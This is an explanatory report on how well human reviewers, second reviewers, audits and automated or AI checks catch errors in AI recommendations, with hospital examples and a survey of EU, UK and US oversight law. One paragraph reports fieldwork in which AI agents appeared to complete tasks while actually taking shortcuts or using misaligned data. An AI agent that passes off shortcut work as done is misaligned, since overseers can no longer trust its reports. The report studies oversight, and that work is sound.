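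The benefit varies with how much a person enjoys mental effort, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants in half by this trait and counted an answer as fully correct only if it gave both the right ingredient and the best substitute. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed effort more, and from 3% to 6% in the other half, where the difference was not significant. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

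Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The hospital might require the physician to make a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation for drugs with a narrow safe dose, but not for routine vitamins. It would still have to predict where errors are likely, and the physician would have no such safeguard for the other recommendations.

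### Warnings and training

Warning reviewers that an AI can be wrong takes almost no effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which some people learned how often an AI was wrong, others learned how often it was right, and a control group learned neither. It concludes that warnings reduce how much people adopt an AI's bias. The first two groups received equivalent information, since a system that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, but people often respond differently to the two descriptions.

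A general warning doesn't identify which recommendation is wrong. It may lead the physician to open more records, which would help, or just to reject more recommendations, as Dr Boyd does. The students in the flight simulator had also heard that their aid could fail, but most still followed its wrong instructions.

Training had a mixed record even before AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about common errors of judgement made fewer mistakes on written cases. In another study, training medical students to use cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce their diagnostic errors. Knowing more about AI has not clearly helped either. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found one study in which such knowledge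 had no effect on decisions and one in which it made them worse.

Training in how a particular system fails might work better than general lessons about bias, because it gives the reviewer something to look for. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an untested proposal for breast imaging in which radiologists would get similar training, and would also make a first reading without AI and record it in writing.

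### A nudge for each case

Qazi and colleagues earlier showed that wrong advice from a language model misled doctors who had been trained to use AI. Their June 2026 paper, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports a trial of a remedy based on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to decide. In the trial, 72 physicians trained to use AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

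Physicians in the trial's nudge group learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating for the recommendation and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average verdict of three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, and the nudge group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

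This is one of the more encouraging results for a single reviewer, but the score combines the three sound recommendations with the three faulty ones, so we can't tell how the nudge affected each group. It may have raised scores on the faulty ones by about 15 points without affecting the sound ones, or raised them by about 20 while lowering scores on the sound ones by 5. In a hospital with a 5% error rate, the first effect would help and the second would do harm.

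Physicians also saw the two cues together, so the trial can't show which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped because it shows the physician where to look, while the general accuracy figure is the same for every case. But the trial's errors may have been easy for the traffic light to flag, because the researchers had inserted them on purpose and the other three models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Real errors may come from a gap that several models share, in which case the light would be green.

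Showing that the AI is highly certain could make a reviewer less careful. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which showing clinicians how certain the AI was improved their diagnoses overall, but their performance fell when the AI indicated high certainty.

### Planting known errors

A hospital can measure how many errors its own physician catches by placing known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in the review queue. The changes above don't measure this.

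Airports use a version called *threat image projection*. Software inserts the X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, or displays an image of a nonexistent bag containing one. Screeners don't know when this will happen. Afterward, they see a message showing whether they caught or missed the test image. This tests screeners, gives them feedback and lets them see threats more often.

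Neely proposes the same approach for any executive who relies on human review: plant known errors, and measure how often reviewers catch them. Suppose the hospital seeds 50 errors and the physician catches 20. The measured catch rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. Another 50 seeds would probably give a somewhat different figure, so the hospital also needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is:

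(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.4, *n* is 50, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, so the interval is (0.438 ± 0.141) ÷ 1.077, or about 28% to 54%. The hospital can be fairly sure that its physician misses a lot of errors like these, but the share missed could be anywhere from just under half to almost three quarters. If the physician caught 27 of the next 50, the improvement could easily be luck.

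Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five points would take about 370 seeds, or about a year and a half at one per working day. A hospital could finish sooner by combining several physicians' results, but it would learn less about each physician.

A physician who knows about the seeded errors can score better simply by rejecting more recommendations. The hospital should therefore also add recommendations it has confirmed to be correct, much as Evans and colleagues added cancer-free X-rays, and count how many of these recommendations the physician overrides.

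A seeded recommendation must never reach a patient, so the software has to cancel it as soon as someone approves it and tell the physician before anyone acts on it. Even then, each seed takes review time that could have gone to a real patient. Physicians may also start to assume that any strange recommendation is a test.

### Do seeded errors resemble real ones?

The measured catch rate depends heavily on which errors the hospital plants. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of slips, such as mixed-up digits, and 31% of errors about the accounting rules. At those rates, they would catch about 36 of 50 planted errors (72%) if 40 were slips and 10 were rule errors, but about 21 (41%) if 10 were slips and 40 were rule errors. A manager could improve the hospital's score by planting more slips and fewer rule errors.

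Real errors that someone discovered later, with the patient's details changed, make better seeds than invented ones. But they exclude the mistakes that nobody has caught, which the physician is probably least likely to catch. The hospital should therefore report a separate catch rate for each type of error and treat the overall rate as an optimistic estimate.

Seeding also changes the catch rate it measures. If the system is wrong 0.5% of the time, one seed a day raises the share of the recommendations the physician sees that are wrong to 2.1%. People find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so the physician may catch more real errors too. That is a good reason to keep seeding, but the measured rate won't apply once the seeds stop.

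### Time, workload and breaks

A *minimum review time* keeps the approve button inactive for a set period. The closest test is the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, which delayed the AI's suggestion rather than the approval. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the other forcing designs. A timer on the approve button is still an untested recommendation. It would stop a physician from approving ten cases in a minute, but it wouldn't ensure that the physician spends the wait reviewing the case.

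These experiments also did not test a cap on the number of recommendations per reviewer, and whether a cap helps depends on what happens to the cases above it. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, and a physician catches half of the errors when reviewing 60 recommendations a day and 70% when reviewing 40. The physician would catch an average of 1.5 errors a day at the higher volume and 1.4 at the lower one. If the hospital let the remaining 20 recommendations take effect without review, it would therefore catch fewer errors in total. If it held them back, 20 patients would wait for treatment. To review them all at the slower pace, it would have to pay for another half-time physician.

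The evidence for breaks is better, but it comes from monitoring experiments like Mackworth's. No experiment described here has tested scheduled breaks for people who sign off on recommendations. Breaks are still worth trying because they take little time.

### Feedback on misses

Researchers have tested feedback more thoroughly. Regular scores nearly stopped the decline in Robison and colleagues' monitoring task. But feedback on every decision can teach people to rely on the AI. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching study in which people learned after each decision whether they had been right, and relied on the AI more after it had repeatedly given correct advice. In the hospital, 57 of the day's 60 results would show that the system was right. Reporting only the misses would avoid this, but could make the physician overestimate how often the system fails.

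Physicians may also fail to learn from outcomes they can see. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports two experiments with an AI that wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to an invented treatment. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and for neither group in the other. The physicians could see from the outcomes that the AI's classification made no difference, yet they continued to trust it. Telling physicians which error they missed and showing them the evidence against it, as threat image projection does, is probably more useful than giving them a table of outcomes to interpret.

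### Making rejection as easy as approval

A tired physician has a reason to approve a recommendation if approving takes one click and rejecting requires writing a paragraph. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, having to type a correction lowered both the catch rate and the false override rate, so removing the extra work should raise both.

One possible change is for a hospital to ask physicians for a short reason whether they approve or reject a recommendation. For an approval, the reason could be which laboratory result they looked at. This would make approving take as much effort as rejecting and might prompt some verification, but physicians could also enter the same reason every time.

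Rejecting a recommendation may expose a physician to legal risk as well as take extra clicks. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. A physician who believes this has a reason to approve a doubtful recommendation even when the screen makes rejection easy. The hospital can at least avoid adding a penalty of its own, such as counting rejections against a physician's productivity.

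### Nothing to check against

Suppose the system has used another patient's kidney result, and the sign-off screen shows only the system's copy. A physician who chooses a dose before seeing the recommendation will start from the same wrong number, reach the same wrong dose, and take the system's agreement as confirmation. A longer wait, a lighter workload or more sleep won't help, because the screen shows no sign of the error.

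A warning could make the physician reject more recommendations, but the physician would reject correct doses as often as doses with this error. A physician who rejected 30% of all doses would catch 30% of these errors and override 30% of the correct doses. In signal detection terms, the physician's sensitivity to this error is zero, so a warning can change only the criterion, which is how readily the physician rejects a dose. Seeding errors of this type would reveal the problem, because the physician would reject them no more often than correct doses.

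To catch the mistake, the physician needs the original laboratory record and time to open it.

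## Do second reviewers, audits or automated checks protect better?

A second physician looking at the same screen would miss the swapped kidney result too. Another check protects patients only if it catches errors the first one misses. That depends on how much the two checks differ and how good each one is.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

Suppose each of two physicians misses 60% of wrong recommendations. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 36% of the errors (60% × 60%), so the second physician raises the catch rate from 40% to 64%. But two checks often fail on the same cases, a tendency called *correlated misses*. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

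*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

At a correlation of 0, the two physicians miss errors independently, while at 1 they always miss the same ones. At 0.5, both miss 36% + (0.5 × 24%), or 48%, of errors. Of the hospital's 60 monthly errors, the second physician would then catch about seven that the first missed, instead of the 14 expected at a correlation of 0.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they never confer. Suppose half of the errors come from wrong values that the sign-off screen repeats, so nobody can detect them from the screen, and two physicians each independently catch 80% of the rest. Each physician misses 60% of all errors, and both miss the same 52%, a correlation of about 0.67. Ten physicians reading that screen would still miss half of the errors.

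Advice from the same AI can also make people's judgements more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper from the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial on one paper proves little, but an editor who saw the first set of ratings could easily mistake them for four independent opinions.

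A second reviewer also overrides some correct recommendations, so the hospital has to decide what happens when the two reviewers disagree. The table uses the hypothetical reviewer from the residual error calculation, who catches 40% of errors and overrides 3% of correct recommendations. It assumes the system is wrong 5% of the time and the two reviewers' decisions are unrelated.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
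|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| One reviewer | 40% | 3% | 49 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 64% | 5.9% | 55 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 16% | 0.1% | 43 |

Letting either physician override catches the most errors but produces the worst decisions, because needless overrides nearly double. Requiring both to agree on an override catches few errors but almost eliminates needless overrides. If missed errors do more than about one and a half times as much harm as the errors reviewers introduce, letting either physician override becomes the best of the four rules.

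### Double checks of medication

Hospitals have decades of experience with second reviewers because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. In an *independent* double check, each nurse works out the answer separately. In a *primed* one, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the dose to expect.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) is a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses almost always did one. But only 36 checks (1%) were independent, and 92.5% were primed, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Errors were not significantly less common with these required checks than with single checks. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average,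 or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Nurses also chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses that didn't require it, and errors were less common among those doses. They may have checked more attentively because they had a reason to ask for help. But the study was observational, so the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, warns that a documented check isn't necessarily an independent one. A rule that requires two people, such as the AI Act's rule for some biometric identifications, therefore protects more if they work separately.

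An earlier review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. This is reasonable because studies of mostly primed checks can't show that independent ones fail.

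A later randomised simulation tested independent checks directly by having 82 nurses from two children's hospitals give medicines with planted errors, using either a single check or an independent double check. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double checks caught 77.7%. Two nurses who each missed errors at the single-check rate would have caught about 89% together if their misses were unrelated. In the formula, the shortfall corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses.

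Double checks helped only experienced nurses, whose catch rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double checks, a difference that was not significant. Double checks also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

### Checking less because someone else will

Some of that shortfall probably came from reduced effort rather than shared blind spots. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists use the term *social loafing* for people putting less effort into a shared task than they would alone.

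*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. People who had a partner and expected only a team score cross-checked the system less often and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, the pairs did no better than one person. When people expected individual feedback, they checked about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person. A hospital with two reviewers should score each of them separately and tell them in advance.

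One of the two reviewers can be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks correctly identified 91 of the 96 defects, and the other five all came in the last quarter of the task. Students who received the marked boards found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

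Both groups searched almost all of each board, took their time and said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that students working after the robot paid less attention as they looked, so a hospital that timed its reviewers or tracked their mouse movements might not have noticed a problem. If students left the robot's correct marks in place, they and the robot together still missed fewer than two of the 96 defects.

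*Lean back or lean in?* also describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people inspected chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. In the hospital, a second physician who can see the first one's approvals would probably also come to check less. Hiding the first physician's verdict until the second has decided would remove that cue, but the second would still know that someone else had looked.

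### One radiologist and an AI

Breast screening offers the best test of replacing a second reviewer with software. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher.

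The table combines the trial's screening results, from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), with its final results, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026). The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due.

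| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
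| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false positives did not rise significantly. Interval cancers, which matter most for judging what the readers missed, were 12% less common with AI support, but the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set an increase of 20% as the acceptable limit, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

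AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have been diagnosed in that time without AI support. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but other women may have had cancers that would never have harmed them, and treating those would cause side effects with no benefit. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these cases.

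One radiologist with AI can do well here partly because the task is narrow. The radiologist has trained for years to answer the same question about every woman, and can check the AI's score against independent evidence, the mammogram itself. The trial also kept two radiologists for the highest-risk cases, where a second opinion was most likely to matter.

Breast screening also has a measurable outcome. Further tests show whether a recalled woman has cancer, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that readers missed. Researchers could therefore test the whole arrangement before hospitals adopted it. By contrast, the hospital's physician approves hundreds of different treatments from a computed summary, and usually nobody learns whether another treatment would have worked better.

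In the eye-tracking study of mammography, wrong AI advice made radiologists look less at cancers. MASAI doesn't refute that finding, because it measured the net effect of good and bad advice. It also didn't separate the improvement due to the AI's marks from the improvement due to its choice of which cases got two readers. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't support screening without a radiologist.

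### What an audit can find

An audit examines a sample of decisions after the fact. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. So if an auditor examines 300 cases and finds no errors, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, the auditor would need to examine about 3,000 cases and find no errors.

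These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every error in the sample. An auditor who catches only 40% of errors, like the invented reviewer, has a 70% chance of finding at least one error in 300 cases, and would need about 750 cases to reach 95%. Seeding the audit sample with known errors would show what share of them the hospital's auditor catches.

An auditor can spend more time on each case than a reviewer signing off on recommendations. At an hour per case, one auditor can check 300 cases in less than eight working weeks, opening the original laboratory records and seeing what happened to each patient. A larger sample can also reveal patterns such as the undertreatment of older women.

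An audit can't protect the patients it doesn't sample. The hospital makes 14,400 recommendations a year. If 1% of its final decisions are wrong, that is 144 errors, and a random sample of 300 will contain about three. Even those three patients may already have received the wrong treatment. The audit protects future patients only if the hospital uses the findings to repair the system.

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar view of AI agents from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Some agents appeared to complete a task, but closer review showed they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh therefore want audits to cover how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. Because an audit can't restore a deleted file, they also want live monitoring and limits, set before an agent starts, on what it may do. They place responsibility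 for these safeguards on the companies that build and deploy agents, not on one user.

### Sending only some cases to a person

In *selective review*, people check only the recommendations that look uncertain or would do serious harm if wrong. They spend their time where it is most useful. They also see a higher proportion of errors, which should make errors easier to notice and needless overrides less of a problem.

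In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had a second AI judge whether each of 1,918 AI-written sentences was factually accurate. They sampled its judgement of each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of samples that agreed. Where confidence was 62% or lower, they used the majority verdict of people instead.

The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and people alone 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People improved the result despite being less accurate on average, because their verdicts were used only where the AI was weak. Each verdict combined several people's ratings, though, so one reviewer would probably have helped less.

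The method fails when the system is confident and wrong. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, and that about 125 of them were in sentences no person reviewed because the AI's confidence was above the threshold. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, accuracy could not have risen above 93.5%. An organisation that needed 95% would have to have people review more cases.

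The same reasoning shows how much review a target requires. If a share *a* of the system's errors goes to reviewers, who fix a share *cr* of those, the residual error rate is *e*(1 − *acr*), ignoring any errors they add. To reach a target *t*, the hospital therefore needs:

*a* ≥ (1 − *t*/*e*) ÷ *cr*

The hypothetical reviewer fixes 36% of the errors in the cases they review. To lower the error rate from 5% to 4%, the reviewed cases would have to contain at least 56% of all errors. Reviewing every case would lower the rate only to 3.2%, so a stricter target, such as 3%, requires better reviewers or a better system.

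A system's confidence is a poor guide to errors that begin in the data. If the system has another patient's kidney result, it will recommend the wrong dose with full confidence, because nothing in its calculation looks doubtful. Having a physician review high-stakes cases, such as every dose of a dangerous drug, helps with some of these errors. But if the system overlooks a tumour and recommends a routine antibiotic, the mistake itself makes the case look low-stakes. To find out how often this happens, the hospital has to audit a random sample of the confident, low-stakes cases.

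### Automated checks

A program could easily catch the swapped kidney result by comparing the patient number on each laboratory record with the number on the recommendation. It could do this for all 2,000 inputs and all 60 patients without tiring. But it would catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. If a nurse had labelled the blood sample with the wrong name, the numbers would match and the program would pass the result.

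A weaker second check can protect better than a stronger one if its misses overlap less with the first reviewer's. If two physicians each miss 60% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 48%. Replacing the second physician with a program that catches only 30% of errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the first physician's, lowers the joint miss rate to 42% (60% × 70%).

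Organisations can also have another AI do the checking. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 runs in which teams of AI agents had failed at a task. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The researchers conclude that an independent judge reading this unused evidence could have caught many of the failures.

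However, they didn't run such a judge. Claude, an AI model, did the labelling and had the information that every run had failed. A checker in real use wouldn't have that information, and would have to distinguish contradictions that signal failure from harmless ones in runs that are going well.

Like a human reviewer, an AI critic can make good work worse. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) tested an AI critic on data-cleaning plans. The AI that wrote the plans accepted 95.3% of the critic's comments, but about half of the steps it added in response addressed problems that didn't exist. Results improved by 3.2 percentage points on hard tasks, where the first plan was usually poor, and fell by 6.3 points on easy tasks, where the first plan was usually right.

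Some AI judges also seem to check less once they have help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an AI critic improved a weaker AI judge's verdicts only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. One judge that gained nothing from a critic verified answers itself in 67% to 82% of cases without one and in 16% to 31% with one. When critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong answers instead of inventing objections, so they would tend to miss the same errors as a trusting reviewer.

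Adding more copies of the same AI doesn't solve this. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had panels of AI judges discuss which of two statements was true. Panels of seven copies of one model did no better than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed models, but it didn't improve accuracy in panels of identical copies. In those panels, judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer whether or not it was right.

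### AI help for the person checking

An AI can also help the reviewer instead of giving its own verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simple forms of help on people who knew that an AI's answers were usually but not always correct. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and the AI answered 75% of them correctly.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to the AI, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI every time. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but the gain in overall accuracy was not significant.

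The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online after seeing the AI's answer. Half also received an AI-written list of points to look up. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers. With such a small group, this may have been chance.

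Researching the AI's answer made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any fact that supported part of the answer as support for the whole. Similarly, a plausibility check could make a physician more confident in a recommendation based on the wrong kidney result.

Arguments for both sides had a clearer benefit in Carro and colleagues' experiments, which involved 507 people. Participants judged statements about unfamiliar scientific topics, and about half started with a false belief. Participants' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two AIs, but did not improve when a single AI argued for one side. However, 58% is not far above guessing, and the researchers had made sure that one debater always defended the truth, whereas a hospital can't guarantee that either of its AIs will know the right treatment.

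In the same experiments, combining people's separate verdicts after the debate, giving more weight to confident ones, produced 65% accuracy. Group discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

Jain and colleagues raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3% by showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, for the sentences where it was least confident. Showing the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict led people to rely on it too much. As people got better at the task, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful.

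An assistant may share the errors of the system it is helping to check. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, the same model wrote the answers and the lists of points to research, and experts judged only about 40% of those points likely to help. In the hospital, an assistant that reads the system's copy of the kidney result will support the wrong dose. If it just opens the original laboratory record instead, the physician may notice that the numbers differ.

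## What does the law require of the reviewer, and who answers for a wrong approval?

Laws on human review mostly regulate the conditions of review, such as the reviewer's training, authority and access to information. None of the laws described here sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A hospital could therefore comply even if its physician misses most of the system's errors. It could also be in breach for keeping no records of the reviews, even if the physician catches most of the errors.

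### What the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's official text, which includes amendments up to July 2026. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely.

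The article names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on a system, especially one that makes recommendations. This is a modest requirement, since people who know an aid can fail often follow its mistakes anyway.

Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. A hospital might comply by having a trained person monitor the recommendations, if that suited the risk. But a sign-off on every treatment wouldn't be enough if the physician had no way to interpret the recommendations. It is also unclear how much a supplier has to do, because overseers need abilities like this only "as appropriate and proportionate".

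The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking someone out of a crowd by comparing camera images with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says this is because a wrong match can have significant consequences. It adds that having the system log both verifications automatically could be enough. But a log can't show whether the second person looked at the faces or just agreed with the first, as nurses often do when double-checking each other's work.

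EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In those settings, a wrong match could get someone arrested or turned away at a border.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The hospital's system would probably belong to the second group.

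Once the duties apply, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must choose overseers with the right competence, training and authority, and must support them, but it may lack the information to do this well. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff at a bank on a compliance checklist for recruitment tools that use another company's language model. If that company keeps technical details secret, the firm that builds the tool can't pass them on, and the employer may struggle to oversee the tool. A recruiter could then have the authority to reject a score but be unable to find out what it was based on.

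### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Under the first two, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

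European data protection authorities finalised guidelines in 2018 that stop organisations from avoiding the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee approve every output. A token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts whether people will repay their debts. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA refused to reveal how it weighted her data, calling this a trade secret, and said that its customers made the actual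 decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If it had held that only the bank made a decision, the applicant could not have demanded an explanation from the agency, which knew how the score worked, but only from the bank, which didn't know.

After this ruling, a bank employee's signature matters less than what the employee does with the score. The ruling doesn't set a threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, and approval rates can't provide one, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every recommendation from an accurate system. It would be more useful to know how often applicants with low scores get a loan after review, and why.

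The UK has a similar test, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions by default, provided that people are told about them and can comment, contest them and obtain human intervention. Decisions using sensitive data, such as health records, face stricter limits. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

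In guidance written under the earlier law, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all available input data, and take other factors into account. The hospital's physician could not literally consider all the data, because just reading it would take 33 hours a day. Under the European guidelines, reviewers should consider only the relevant data. That is more realistic, but someone still has to work out which of the 2,000 inputs are relevant to a particular patient.

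California's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, do not cover a system if its human review meets three conditions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the review meets these conditions, the company does not have to tell people about the system or offer them an opt-out or an appeal, even though the reviewer may catch few errors.

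### Colorado's presumption

Having a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system from Colorado's law as easily. That law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers technology that guides or assists decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, if its output "materially influences" the decision.

The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026, which Staney (2026) quotes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. If a system scores, ranks or makes a recommendation about a person, and someone reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output influenced the decision. The organisation using the system can rebut this presumption only with evidence about the review.

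The rules give the example of a hiring manager who looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the manager could probably rebut it with evidence of the rest of the review. A manager who hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else couldn't rebut it.

The table lists the kinds of evidence that Staney describes and what each one fails to establish.

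| Evidence about the review | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The reviewer analysed substantial other information | Whether that information could have exposed an error |
| The reviewer had the time reasonably necessary | Whether the reviewer used it |
| The reviewer had authority to conduct an independent review | Whether using it would have harmed the reviewer's career |
| The reviewer had expertise in the subject | Whether the expertise covered this kind of error |
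| The organisation made a decision that went against the output | Whether that decision was right |

An employer that wanted the last kind of evidence, a record of disagreements, could encourage recruiters to overrule the system now and then. If the system was accurate, most of those overrides would be needless.

According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, one of two standards the attorney general considered earlier would have let employers rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. This judge-first review doesn't reliably make decisions more accurate, but it produces good evidence that the reviewer thought independently.

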